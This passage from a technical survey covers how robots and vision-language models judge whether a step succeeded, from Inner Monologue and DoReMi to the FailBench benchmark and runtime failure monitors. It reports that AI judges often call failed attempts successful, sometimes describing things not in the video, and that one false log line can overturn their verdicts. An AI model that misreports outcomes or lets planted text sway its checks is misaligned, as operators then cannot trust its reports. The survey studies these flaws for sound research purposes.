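Across the eight tasks, a planner given only a list of objects at the start succeeded 38% of the time on average. Adding a success verdict after each action raised this to 43%, and replacing the verdict with a list of completed subgoals raised it to 51%. The subgoal list helps because a verdict covers only the latest action. In one example plan, the arm puts a cyan block in a corner, followed by a yellow block and a brown one, but by the end the cyan block has moved. A verdict on the last action would still be "yes", because that action succeeded, but the subgoal list no longer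 includes the cyan block, so the planner puts it back.

The gain depended on the task. Success at putting blocks in bowls of the same colour rose from 56% to 70% with verdicts and to 82% with subgoals, but success at moving all the blocks to one side or corner stayed at about 30% regardless of feedback.

Knowing when a task is finished can make a large difference even without a language model. The researchers trained a policy directly on four of the tasks. On simple pick-and-place, it succeeded 24% of the time when it ran for a fixed number of steps, and 74% when the simulator signaled when to stop. The policy failed every trial of the four tasks it wasn't trained on, while the planner with subgoal feedback succeeded 82% and 86% of the time on two of them.

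### The real tabletop

The second experiment used a real arm, and the feedback combined a learned model with written rules. MDETR, an existing object detector, found the objects in the camera image. A rule then compared the object's new position with the intended one and reported success if they were close enough, which meant within 3 cm for stacking 4 cm blocks. That limit is loose for such small blocks, but a stricter one would have reported some successful stacks as failures because MDETR often misjudged a block's centre.

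The robot had to finish a three-block tower and sort fruit from bottles, with ten runs of each task. Noise in the arm's movements again caused extra failures.

| Feedback to the planner | Tower | Sorting | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object list at the start only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Object list after every step | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Success verdicts | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Object list and success verdicts | 100% | 80% | 90% |

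The two kinds of feedback fixed different problems. At the start of the tower task, one block hid another, so a planner without an updated object list had a 50% chance of making the right plan. A planner without success verdicts could see the hidden block later but did not retry failed placements. With 20 runs per row, the exact figures are uncertain, but the jump from 9 successes to 18 is too large to attribute to chance.

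### The kitchen

For the third experiment, Huang and colleagues used SayCan's robot, skills and value functions in a mock office kitchen, along with the learned success detector described above. People supplied the list of visible objects, because the researchers wanted to know how much accurate scene feedback would help. In half of the conditions, people also interfered while a skill was running to make it fail. The robot could recover from some of these disturbances by retrying the same skill, but others required a different one.

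| Type of task | SayCan | With success detection | With object feedback as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, undisturbed | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Manipulation and driving, undisturbed | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers, undisturbed | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Manipulation, disturbed | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Manipulation and driving, disturbed | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers, disturbed | 0.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
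| All 120 evaluations | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

SayCan almost never recovered from a disturbance. With both kinds of feedback, the robot did as well on the disturbed tasks that involved driving as on the undisturbed ones. On the disturbed drawer tasks, adding the object list to the success verdicts did not improve the results, perhaps because the robot mostly just needs to pull again when a drawer fails to open. The 120 evaluations are spread over so many conditions that each has few trials, so differences between individual conditions are less reliable than the overall trend.

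The 60.4% also depends on people identifying the objects in the scene. On ten representative episodes, the researchers tested two object detectors that could have replaced them. Of the objects ViLD reported, 89% were present, but it missed 28% of the objects that were there. MDETR missed only 12.5%, but just 40% of the objects it reported were present, so a planner using its list would often have planned around objects that weren't there.

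### What the detector's two errors do to the plan

A false alarm from the success detector leads to an unnecessary retry, but after a missed failure the planner continues as if the step had succeeded, and nothing in the prompt shows otherwise. Huang and colleagues describe missed failures as making the environment partly unobservable in an adversarial way.

A small calculation shows the difference. Let a skill succeed with probability *p*. The detector raises a false alarm on a share *f* of successes and misses a share *m* of failures, and the robot repeats the skill until the detector reports success. The probability that the skill has then really worked is

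p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)m].

With *p* = 0.6, *f* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.2 (invented numbers), the success rate is 87%, compared with 60% without a detector, and the robot needs 1.6 attempts on average. Eliminating false alarms would raise the success rate only to 88% and reduce the average by about a tenth of an attempt. Eliminating missed failures would raise the success rate to 100% but add about a quarter of an attempt to the average.

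The formula assumes that attempts, and the detector's errors on them, are independent. A real detector may make the same error each time, for instance when the arm hides the object from the camera. Repeated false alarms could then keep the robot on one step indefinitely.

The planners also sometimes ignored correct feedback and proposed skills with objects that were not in the scene. Feedback reduced planning failures in the kitchen overall, but it introduced failures that SayCan could not have, such as those caused by wrong verdicts. These planners used language models from 2022. The 2025 models that Shaji and colleagues tested made better use of failure messages.

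### DoReMi: checking while the skill runs

Inner Monologue checks the result only after a skill has ended. If a robot drops a box at the start of a walk across the room, it will finish the walk before the planner is told. In *DoReMi* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the language model writes constraints along with each step. For "go to the grey table", the constraint might be that the robot is holding the box. Every 0.2 seconds, a VLM answers a yes-or-no question about each constraint from the camera image. If any answer is "no", the robot abandons the skill, and the planner chooses a new one with the violation noted in its prompt.

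Constraints can also apply to later steps. For example, once a red block is on a brown one, it must stay there while the robot places the next block. Asking a VLM narrow questions has another advantage over asking it to describe the scene, because a general description may leave out a fact the planner needs.

Guo and colleagues compared DoReMi with SayCan and Inner Monologue on a simulated humanoid robot that met unexpected obstacles or dropped things at random. They also gave one version of Inner Monologue perfect feedback from the simulator. These are the success rates under the strongest disturbances:

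| Task | SayCan | Inner Monologue | Inner Monologue, perfect feedback | DoReMi | DoReMi, fine-tuned VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | 40% | 40% | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Move a box | 42% | 46% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Collect food | 18% | 21% | 96% | 37% | 91% |

Perfect feedback at the end of a skill did not help with obstacles, because by then the robot had already run into them. In the box task, the robot succeeded with this feedback but took 61 seconds on average, compared with 37 seconds with the fine-tuned DoReMi, which made it turn back as soon as the box fell.

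On the food task, the quality of the detector mattered more than the timing. The scene contained many objects, and the unmodified VLM, BLIP-2, raised false alarms in 27 of 105 checks and missed 8 of 33 violations. At five checks a second, that false-alarm rate could almost immediately interrupt a skill that was going well. Fine-tuning BLIP-2 on only 128 image-text pairs cut the errors to 6 false alarms and 1 missed violation. The fine-tuned detector also worked with new kinds of food and new backgrounds.

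In tests on a real humanoid robot, with people knocking objects away, DoReMi with a fine-tuned VLM succeeded 90% of the time at collecting food and 80% at stacking blocks, compared with 20% and 10% for Inner Monologue. Most of that gap probably comes from the fine-tuning, because DoReMi with the unmodified VLM reached only 20% on both tasks. However, Guo and colleagues did not test Inner Monologue with the fine-tuned VLM.

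DoReMi also relies on the planner for part of the check, because the VLM looks only for violations of constraints that the language model has written. If none of those constraints requires a cup to stay upright, the robot can spill the coffee without being interrupted.

### REFLECT: finding out why a step failed

A report that a step failed does not include the reason. In one of Inner Monologue's demonstrations, the robot could not lift a purple block because the researchers had made it too heavy. After the planner was given this reason as a hint, it proposed finding a lighter block. In *REFLECT*, Liu, Bahety and Song (2023) tried to produce such reasons automatically from a record of the whole episode.

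The record has three levels of detail. The lowest turns camera images, depth readings and sound into a list of objects, their states and their relative positions. The middle level keeps a written description of each moment when something changed, such as when a new object appeared in the gripper or there was a noise. The top level keeps only the situation at the end of each subgoal.

A language model, GPT-4 in the experiments, goes through the subgoals in order and judges whether each one succeeded. In one episode, where the robot has to boil water, the check fails at 0:44 because the pot should be on the stove but isn't. The system then retrieves the more detailed record up to that time, which shows an empty gripper at 0:36 and the sound of something dropping. The model concludes that the robot dropped the pot on the way to the stove.

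If every subgoal has succeeded but the task has failed, the plan is probably at fault. The model then receives the plan, the final state of the room and the goal. In another episode, the robot put the pot on the fourth burner but turned on the second. The correction was to turn the second off and the fourth on.

Liu and colleagues created 100 failed episodes in a simulated household and recorded 30 more with a real arm in a toy kitchen. In simulation, people rated 88% of the explanations for execution failures as correct and informative, and 84% of those for planning failures. The explanation went to a planner that had to complete the task from where the robot had stopped:

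| Type of failure | Corrected without an explanation | Corrected with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | 41.9% | 79.1% |
| Planning | 56.1% | 80.7% |

Without an explanation, the planner sometimes repeated the original plan. For example, when a cup in the coffee machine left no room for a mug, the planner tried to insert the mug again. With the explanation, it first moved the cup out of the way.

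The simulated results depend on perfect recognition of objects and their states. In the toy kitchen, where the system had to recognise them itself, the share of good explanations for execution failures fell to 69%, and to 50% without sound. The researchers did not test corrections there. REFLECT's record also captures little about forces and fine movements, so it is less useful when the policy itself controls the robot's movements badly. Because every episode in the dataset is a failure, the results do not show how often REFLECT would report a failure in a task that had succeeded.

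### Replanning without a verdict

Some planners benefit from new observations even when no component judges success. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) studied image-based world models, without a language model. The planner generates many sequences of movements. The world model predicts a compressed representation of the final image for each sequence, and the planner favours sequences whose prediction is close to an image of the goal.

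In one simulated task, an agent had to push a ball through a U-shaped maze. When it made one plan and carried it out to the end, it succeeded in 111 of 144 episodes, or 77.1%. When it carried out only the first part of each plan, looked at the result and planned again, it succeeded in 131, or 91.0%.

The sixfold increase in search from planning six times does not explain the gain. With a much smaller search for each plan, replanning still reached 89.6% while considering 1,920 sequences per episode, compared with 9,000 for a single plan with the large search. When the task was pushing a T-shaped block, however, replanning with the large search added only 0.7 percentage points.

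Replanning also hid a weakness in the world model's predictions. After the large search on the maze, the model's top-ranked sequence succeeded 75.7% of the time, and a random choice from the final candidates succeeded 76.9%. Zhang and Li therefore recommend reporting both a model's success rate and how well it ranks actions. A robot that can look again after each step may do well with a poor predictor, as long as it can undo its early mistakes.

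### The loop in Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind's recent robot systems use the same loop, but a single VLM now does both the planning and the success detection. The company's technical report, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), describes a model called Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (ER stands for embodied reasoning) that divides a task into steps and passes each one to a VLA. The ER model uses camera images to decide when to start the next step, so unlike a model that only rereads its own plan, it has fresh evidence. But if it cannot recognise an object or relation properly, both its plan and its judgement of whether a step succeeded may be wrong.

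The report divides the failures on eight long tasks, such as packing a suitcase and sorting rubbish, by their cause:

| Cause of a failed subtask | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner and detector | ER 1.5 as planner and detector |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA could not complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| All failures | 44.5% | 22% |

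The specialised model helped mostly by planning better. Errors in success detection were the smallest category with either model. Still, if such errors were independent, a rate of 4% per subtask would give about a 31% chance of at least one during the nine-step task of putting blocks in a drawer.

A detector that watches a moving robot also has to be fast. In one test, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* sent images to the models five times a second and scored the latest answer available at each moment. A slow model can be right about the image it received but wrong about the present, because the robot has since moved. The VLA can sometimes react by itself. When a bottle slipped from a humanoid's right hand and landed near its left, the VLA's next written thought was to pick it up with the left hand. This is one example, and the report gives no rate for such recoveries.

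The next version, ER 1.6, came out in April 2026. In *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Graesser and Xu (2026) call success detection the "engine of autonomy" because it lets the robot choose between retrying a step and moving on to the next. They emphasise combining several cameras, since an overhead camera and a wrist camera can each miss what the other shows.

ER 2 followed in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that ER 2 detects success from continuous video instead of still images, so it can detect a spill or a slip during the action. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, in which the system corrects itself when a step fails.

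The basic sequence has changed little since 2022. In Google's developer guide *Robotics with streaming*, the model selects an action, waits for the robot to finish, receives the result and picks the next action. Video also shows how far a step has progressed. Google's *Video understanding* explains how to ask ER 2 when a task was completed or which of five levels of progress it has reached. If the task was not completed, the answer to the first question is empty. A robot can use the answer to repeat the failed step without restarting the whole task.

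Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 finds the moment of a key event with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds, but chooses the right level of progress with 57.4% accuracy. An error of a second does not matter once a mug is on the shelf, but it could make a robot overfill a cup. Neither accuracy figure separates missed failures from false alarms, so they do not show how often a robot would carry on after a failed step. In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind lists success detection among the intended uses and tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work.

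## FailBench: how well vision-language models judge success

Many robotics groups now use a VLM to judge whether an attempt has worked. The verdict may determine whether the robot retries, which recordings go into a dataset or how much reward a policy receives in training. Most groups have tested their detector only on recordings from the source they developed it on, so it is unclear how well it would work in another laboratory. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests 13 detectors on one set of recordings from 14 sources. The best detector was wrong about a quarter of the time.

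### From a recording to a verdict

A program gives the VLM the instruction and a video, or a few frames from it, and asks whether the robot did what the instruction says. The simplest detectors let the model write "yes" or "no". Others compare the model's scores for the two answers, much as SayCan compares its scores for skill descriptions. With *z* as the score of each answer,

P(success) = exp(z_yes) / [exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)].

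*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) builds a detector this way. It first uses recordings with known outcomes to adjust the scores, so that about 80% of the attempts rated at 80% should be successes. The detector then labels an attempt a success if its probability is above 0.5. A stricter threshold would let fewer failures through but reject more successes.

Early VLMs needed a lot of extra training to judge success. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) found that Flamingo, a DeepMind model, was little better than chance at judging attempts in a simulated household. They fine-tuned it on recordings in which people had marked the moment of success. One set contained 101,789 demonstrations of a robot arm inserting and removing gears of three sizes. An attempt counted as a success only if the model answered "no" for the first clip and "yes" for the last,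 so a gear that was already in place at the start did not count.

The fine-tuned Flamingo model reached a balanced accuracy of 94% to 96% on inserting gears and 82% to 87% on removing them. Separate image classifiers for each of the six tasks did better, at 97% to 99%. When the researchers switched to a camera at the back of the gear basket, three of the six classifiers fell to between 51% and 54%, while Flamingo lost less than 8 points on every task.

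Flamingo did worse on new tasks than on new camera angles. On household instructions with unfamiliar objects or actions, it scored 59%, while people scored about 88%. On first-person videos of people doing chores, it scored 99% on the training videos and 62% on new ones. *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection* (Luo, 2024) reports a similar problem with MiniGPT-4, an open VLM. A handful of recordings from the test environment were enough to train an accurate detector, but a detector trained in one environment transferred poorly to another.

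### How researchers make failures

A detector has to learn from failed attempts, but most robot datasets contain mainly successful ones. Letting a robot fail thousands of times is slow and can be unsafe, so researchers usually create failure examples from successful attempts.

The easiest way to create failure examples is to change only the instruction. In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) paired half of their successful recordings with a different instruction of the same type. For example, a video of a robot lifting a red block might come with the instruction to lift the blue one. They fine-tuned a small VLM on the resulting data and attached three small classifiers to different layers. A weighted vote combines the classifiers' answers with the VLM's, which counts double.

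I-FailSense was right on 91% of new recordings from the simulator it had trained on. It also detected 89% of 400 failures from another simulator, most of them slips and missed grasps that it had never trained on. But that test contained no successes, so a detector that always answered "failure" would have scored 100%. On recordings of real robots, I-FailSense scored 74% after more training. Qwen2.5-VL, a general model roughly twice its size, scored about the same without any such training.

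*Guardian*, by Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), also changes the movements. In a simulator, a program takes a successful run and spoils one step by keeping the gripper open, closing it beside the object, picking up the wrong object or leaving the right one in the wrong place. Nobody can change the movements in a recording of a real robot, so the program instead rewrites the instruction or replaces the final image with the first one, as if the robot had achieved nothing. It creates extra successes by swapping the first and last images of a recording, which turns "open drawer" into "close drawer".

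Guardian also checks plans, so its training data include plans with a missing step, steps in the wrong order or steps that contradict each other. A larger VLM, told what was wrong, wrote out the reasoning for each example. Pacaud and colleagues used about 31,000 examples to fine-tune InternVL3-8B, a general VLM. The fine-tuned model takes images from one or more cameras, showing the scene before and after a step, and writes its reasoning before its verdict.

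*RoboFAC* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines scripted errors in a simulator with mistakes people made on purpose while steering a real robot arm. Its dataset has 9,440 failures and 1,282 successes, or about seven failures for every success.

All of these methods produce labels without manual annotation, because the researchers know what they spoiled. But a detector may learn to recognise the method rather than the failure. For example, a final image identical to the first is an easy sign of failure, but a robot that has tried and failed rarely leaves the scene exactly as it was.

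### What Guardian added to a robot system

Pacaud and colleagues added Guardian to 3D-LOTUS++, a system in which a language model plans and a separate policy carries out each step. Guardian checked the plan and then every step. When it reported a failure, the system either replanned, using Guardian's reasoning as a hint, or repeated the step, with up to three retries. On ten new tasks in simulation, the success rate rose from 45% to 54%. With InternVL3-8B as the checker, before any training on failures, the rate was 49%.

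They also tested the system on a real arm with three tasks: putting food in a box, arranging fruit on plates and stacking cups. In half of the runs, a person moved the objects or swapped one for another while the robot was working. These are the totals over the three tasks:

| Checker | Undisturbed runs completed | Disturbed runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| InternVL3-8B, no failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
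| Trained on failures, verdict only | 41 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Guardian, with written reasoning | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Even the untrained checker helped when people interfered, because the robot had many real failures to correct. In undisturbed runs, the checker seems to have done more harm than good. Pacaud and colleagues attribute this to its difficulty telling successes from failures.

In tests on recordings, Guardian recognised 91% of successful steps and 76% of failed ones. It was best at detecting obvious failures, such as no progress (96%) or a gripper that never closed (86%). It detected only 61% of failures in which the robot moved the right object to the wrong place or left it in the wrong state. Writing out its reasoning increased the time per verdict from 0.68 to 4.3 seconds on one H100, a data-centre chip.

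### Fourteen sources, thirteen detectors

Guardian's results come from the laboratory that built it. FailBench, published in September 2026, compares it with other detectors on data from many laboratories. Navasardyan and colleagues looked at about 30 collections of robot recordings and kept 14, 12 of real robots and two from simulators. They took 2,197 attempts from these collections, 1,176 failures and 1,021 successes, and used the labels that came with each collection. They checked about a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced any whose label was wrong or unclear.

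Three quarters of the failures in FailBench occurred naturally while a policy or a person was controlling the robot. In most of the others, people made the mistake deliberately or edited a successful recording. The benchmark covers failed actions but not bad plans. It also excludes attempts that some of its sources had graded as partly successful, so a detector in daily use would face more borderline cases.

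Each detector received the instruction and the video, or 32 frames if it could not take video, and judged whether the task had succeeded. The scores below are balanced accuracies, so 0.50 equals chance. The mean gives equal weight to 13 of the 14 sources. It excludes the real-robot recordings from REFLECT, which contain only failures and therefore have no balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Type | Mean | Assembly tasks |
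|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | general | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | general | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | general | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | general | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | general | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Guardian | failure detector | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | failure detector | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | robotics | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| ViFailback-8B | failure detector | 0.59 | 0.50 |
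| HY-Embodied-0.5 | robotics | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | general | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | failure detector | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| FailSense-3B (from I-FailSense) | failure detector | 0.50 | 0.49 |

A detector's score on one source is a poor predictor of its score on another. Across sources, Gemini 3 Flash's scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.90, and Guardian's from 0.50 to 0.85.

The assembly recordings show a person steering a robot arm through steps such as grasping, aligning and twisting parts on a standard test board. With only 124 recordings, even a score of 0.60 is hard to distinguish from guessing. Navasardyan and colleagues suggest that scores are low because the parts are small and need precise handling, and because a judge may have to know the board. They also argue that detectors do well when they can judge the outcome by which object moved, and badly when it depends on contact,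 such as whether a peg is fully seated. This fits the assembly scores, but it is based on the examples they looked at, and nobody has yet sorted all the attempts by type of failure and counted them.

### Training on failures can make a detector worse

All five purpose-built detectors scored below the general models from which their developers had trained them:

| Purpose-built detector | Its score | Original model | Original model's score |
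|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | InternVL3-8B | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.555 |
| FailSense-3B | 0.503 | PaliGemma2-3B | 0.506 |

The difference for Guardian and FailSense is too small to be meaningful, so it is safer to say that three models got worse and two did not improve. Guardian's performance also varied by source. It scored far higher than InternVL3 on the two sources its own developers made (0.85 against 0.56 and 0.74 against 0.58), but averaged lower on the other eleven (0.60 against 0.64).

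This also explains how Guardian could help a real robot and still do poorly on FailBench. The robot experiment used the same model of arm, the same number of cameras and the same planning system as one of those two sources. Training on failures can help a robot much like the one the developers planned for, but a detector trained this way should be tested again before it is used on a different robot.

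Chen's RoboJev, from October 2026, shows the same pattern with a newer model. Fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy from 88% to 95% on the type of robot arm in the training data. On recordings from laboratories and robots new to the model, it fell from 79% to 78%. Chen had tried to prevent such losses by penalizing the model for departing from the original model's answers on some of the data. A version trained without the penalty did worse on the new laboratories, though Chen trained each version only once.

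### The base-rate trap

RoboFAC-7B has a published accuracy of 80.6% on recordings of real robots, yet it scored 0.53 on FailBench's sample of the same recordings. Both figures can be right, because accuracy depends on the mix of successes and failures in the test. If a share π of the attempts are failures, and the detector recognises a share *F* of the failures and *S* of the successes, then

accuracy = π × F + (1 − π) × S.

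RoboFAC's test set has 960 failures and 244 successes. A detector that always answers "failure" has *F* = 1 and *S* = 0, so its accuracy is 960/1,204, or 79.7%. The published accuracy is less than one percentage point higher.

FailBench's sample contains 30 failures and 30 successes. RoboFAC-7B recognised all 30 failures but only 2 of the successes, which gives a balanced accuracy of (1 + 0.067)/2 = 0.53. With the original mix, which was 79.7% failures, the same recognition rates would give an accuracy of 0.797 × 1 + 0.203 × 0.067 = 81.1%, close to the published figure. On a robot that succeeds nine times out of ten, accuracy would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.067 = 16%, and the robot would spend most of its time repeating finished work.

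The ViFailback test set has the same problem. It contains 445 failures and 55 successes, so always answering "failure" would score 89%. The general model that ViFailback started from has a published score of 90%.

RoboFAC-7B can still give useful advice. When Ye and colleagues used it to suggest corrections to a real arm, success within five attempts rose from 47.5% to 61.3%, ahead of GPT-4o's 56.3%. The system requested a correction at a fixed point in each attempt, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the model can detect when one is needed.

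### The lean towards success

RoboFAC-7B errs towards "failure", but the general models seem to err more often towards "success". Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the reasoning that Gemma-4-31B, the best open model in their test, wrote before giving wrong verdicts. They followed no fixed protocol and covered only a small share of the errors, so the examples show how a judge can go wrong, but not how often.

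In one recording, a robot has to put an apple in a bowl. After about a minute it drops the apple, and the bowl is empty in every later frame. In the reasoning step for checking the result, Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl, and it labeled the attempt a "success".

In another case, a gripper has to pick up grapes but never closes. From one camera, the grapes appear to lie between its fingers. Two other cameras show them still on the table. Gemma had all three views but wrote that the grapes were inside the gripper and again answered "success".

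Gemma often identified the doubtful point but judged the attempt successful without resolving it. When a toy lay at the mouth of a drawer, its response raised the question of whether the toy was in the drawer or only beside it, but never answered it. After a failed attempt at stacking, it wrote, "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." A judge that needs proof of failure will pass every attempt in which the camera missed the decisive moment. Gemma also counted near-successes as successes. For example, it judged a bolt to be inserted after the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it halfway.

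In a larger test, *FAER* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 16 VLMs on 3,323 episodes of long tasks, such as cleaning a room, and also found that nearly all of them tended to overlook failures. Of the 30 failed attempts from REFLECT, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 12 in the main FailBench comparison and 17 in a later run. Guardian also recognises successes more reliably than failures, even though it was trained on equal numbers of both.

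VLMs don't all err in the same direction. On the mismatched instructions in *I-FailSense*, Qwen2.5-VL recognised 92% of the successes with one camera, but more than a third of the attempts it judged successful were failures. GPT-4o recognised only 25% of the successes in the same test. A team using a VLM as a success detector therefore needs to measure, on its own robot, how often the model misses successes and how often it accepts failures.

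### Why longer reasoning did not help

In FailBench, models wrote more reasoning before wrong verdicts than before right ones. Gemma averaged 1,868 characters before a wrong verdict and 1,464 before a right one. This rules out haste as the main reason models judged failed attempts successful, but the longer reasoning may only reflect harder cases. Testing whether more reasoning helps would require giving the same model the same attempts with different limits on reasoning length.

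Guardian's errors suggest why the benefit of reasoning may be limited. An annotator examined a sample of its wrong verdicts on three sets of real recordings and found that 68% to 93% of them, depending on the set, began with a misdescription of the images. In the rest, the model drew the wrong conclusion from a correct description. If a model wrongly writes that the apple is in the bowl, further reasoning from that description will still lead to a verdict of "success". Reasoning still helped Guardian somewhat. Its accuracy on executed steps was 83%, compared with 80% for a version trained without reasoning.

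### Cropping and voting

If the model misreads the image, a better image may help more than further reasoning. The decisive detail, such as the tip of a peg, often fills only a few dozen pixels in an image of the whole table. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore added a cropping step before the detector judges success. A VLM receives four frames and the instruction, then draws a box around the area most relevant to the judgment. The software crops the video to that box, except for footage from cameras that move with the arm, and passes the result to the detector.

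With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The gain reached 11 points on one set of simulated recordings with a wide view, but scores fell by 2 to 5 points on three other sources. Gemini's score on the assembly tasks rose from 0.57 to 0.59.

Cropping seems to help by removing distractions. With Gemma as the judge, blacking out everything outside the box worked almost as well as cropping, while enlarging the cropped image back to full size removed most of the gain. Cropping requires an extra model call for each attempt.

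The other remedy, a majority vote among the three best detectors, scored 0.78 overall but only 0.55 on the assembly tasks. The best detector alone scored 0.76 overall, at about a third of the cost. All three detectors were wrong together on 134 attempts. If their errors were independent, that would happen on roughly 40 attempts, and the vote should score about 0.83.

### Newer models

FailBench's best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, came out in 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. Chen tested some of them in October 2026 on 268 attempts by one type of low-cost arm, the SO-101, and on 459 attempts from other laboratories and robots. The figures are balanced accuracies:

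| Detector | SO-101 arm | Other laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| RoboJev's original model | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

The last three models received only four frames from one camera, while RoboJev and its original model received ten frames and any available final images from other cameras. More frames might help the newer models too. When Chen gave RoboJev only the final images, it became clearly worse at telling successes from failures in the other laboratories.

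FailBench also used attempts from these two collections, though not the same ones. Its best scores were 0.78 on the first and 0.83 on the second. Newer models therefore seem much better on the SO-101 arm but show no sign of progress on the more varied recordings. Some insertion tasks no longer look difficult. On 80 attempts at unclipping a cable or putting a ring on a peg, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both reached 96%. Chen's tests did not include the assembly board, where the parts are smaller.

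Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable for any model that relies on the video. Chen had a person label 200 clips that hobbyists and researchers had shared online, and for 65 of them the person could not tell whether the robot had succeeded. On the other 135, every model in the table with a recorded score was right at least 92% of the time.

Labels can also depend on conditions that a judge cannot know. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failed episodes in a robot system called OpenRUA. In about a quarter of them, the official success test required something the instruction did not mention, or contradicted the instruction.

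Newer judges are also easy to influence with text. In *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, Zhao and Yang (2026) showed three models short clips and asked whether the robot was getting closer to its goal or further away. All three were more accurate when it was getting closer. Because clip length partly revealed the answer, Zhao and Yang then kept only the clips on which a model also changed its verdict when the frames ran backwards. They paired clips of a robot moving away from its goal with one false log line saying that the task was advancing.

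| Judge | Correct verdicts tested | Overturned by the false line | Overturned by a neutral line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 32 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 74 | 17 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 16 | 7 |

A false report of a setback skewed the models' verdicts in the other direction, so they were relying on the text in general and not just on favorable reports. A warning that the log might be wrong cut GPT-6.1 Sol's overturned verdicts from 32 to 1. Leaving the log out is safer still, because a planner's history can be wrong, as with SayCan's dropped sponge, and a detector that receives it along with the images is no longer an independent check on the planner.

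### What a camera cannot measure

FailBench's results apply to two-fingered grippers working at a table. Only 98 of the attempts use two arms, and none involve a humanoid, a wheeled robot or a multi-fingered hand. The detectors judge finished recordings, so FailBench does not test monitors that read a policy's internal signals while it runs.

FailBench also doesn't test any sense other than vision. The gripper can hide an object from the camera, and *TaF-VLA* (2026), discussing robot policies, points out that cameras don't directly measure contact forces or friction. A gripper closed on a grape can look the same from across the table as one closed just beside it, but only the first meets resistance. Four of FailBench's sources recorded forces or sound, but Navasardyan and colleagues used only the images, as most current detectors do. They name the other signals as a next step.

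Force readings might raise the scores on assembly tasks, since sound improved REFLECT's explanations of failures on a real robot in 2023. This is still an open question, but the recordings needed to answer it already exist.

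## Monitors that watch a skill while it runs

DoReMi can interrupt a skill before the robot does damage, such as knocking a glass off the shelf, but it checks only the constraints the planner has written. Other monitors need no written constraints because they learn from past runs what success or failure looks like. Each time the policy chooses its next movements, the monitor computes a new failure score for the skill and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The robot can then stop, go back a step or ask a person to take over.

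### What a monitor can read

While choosing a movement, a VLA computes long lists of numbers, its *hidden states*. If these follow a recognisable pattern when the robot is failing, a small program can learn to detect it. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. Reading the hidden states takes little extra computation because the policy produces them anyway, but as Navasardyan and colleagues point out, such a monitor is tied to one policy.

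A monitor can also compare a policy's successive plans. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap in time. If one plan takes the robot left around a cup and the next takes it right, the robot may hit the cup. Agia, Sinha and colleagues built a monitor called Sentinel around this comparison in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024).

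A third signal is how much the scene differs from those in successful runs. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses this signal in a monitor called FAIL-Detect. The monitor needs no examples of failure, but it can raise false alarms because a robot can also succeed in an unusual scene.

### SAFE: learning from hidden states

Gu and colleagues wanted one monitor for many tasks, including tasks it had not been trained on. They first plotted the hidden states of the VLA π0-FAST while it performed ten simulated household tasks. The states from failing runs of different tasks moved into the same region of the plot, while those from successful runs stayed outside it. In one run, the states entered the region when the robot dropped a pot.

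The monitor works as follows:

1. Each time the VLA chooses new movements, the software takes the hidden states from its last layer and combines them into one list of numbers, *e*.
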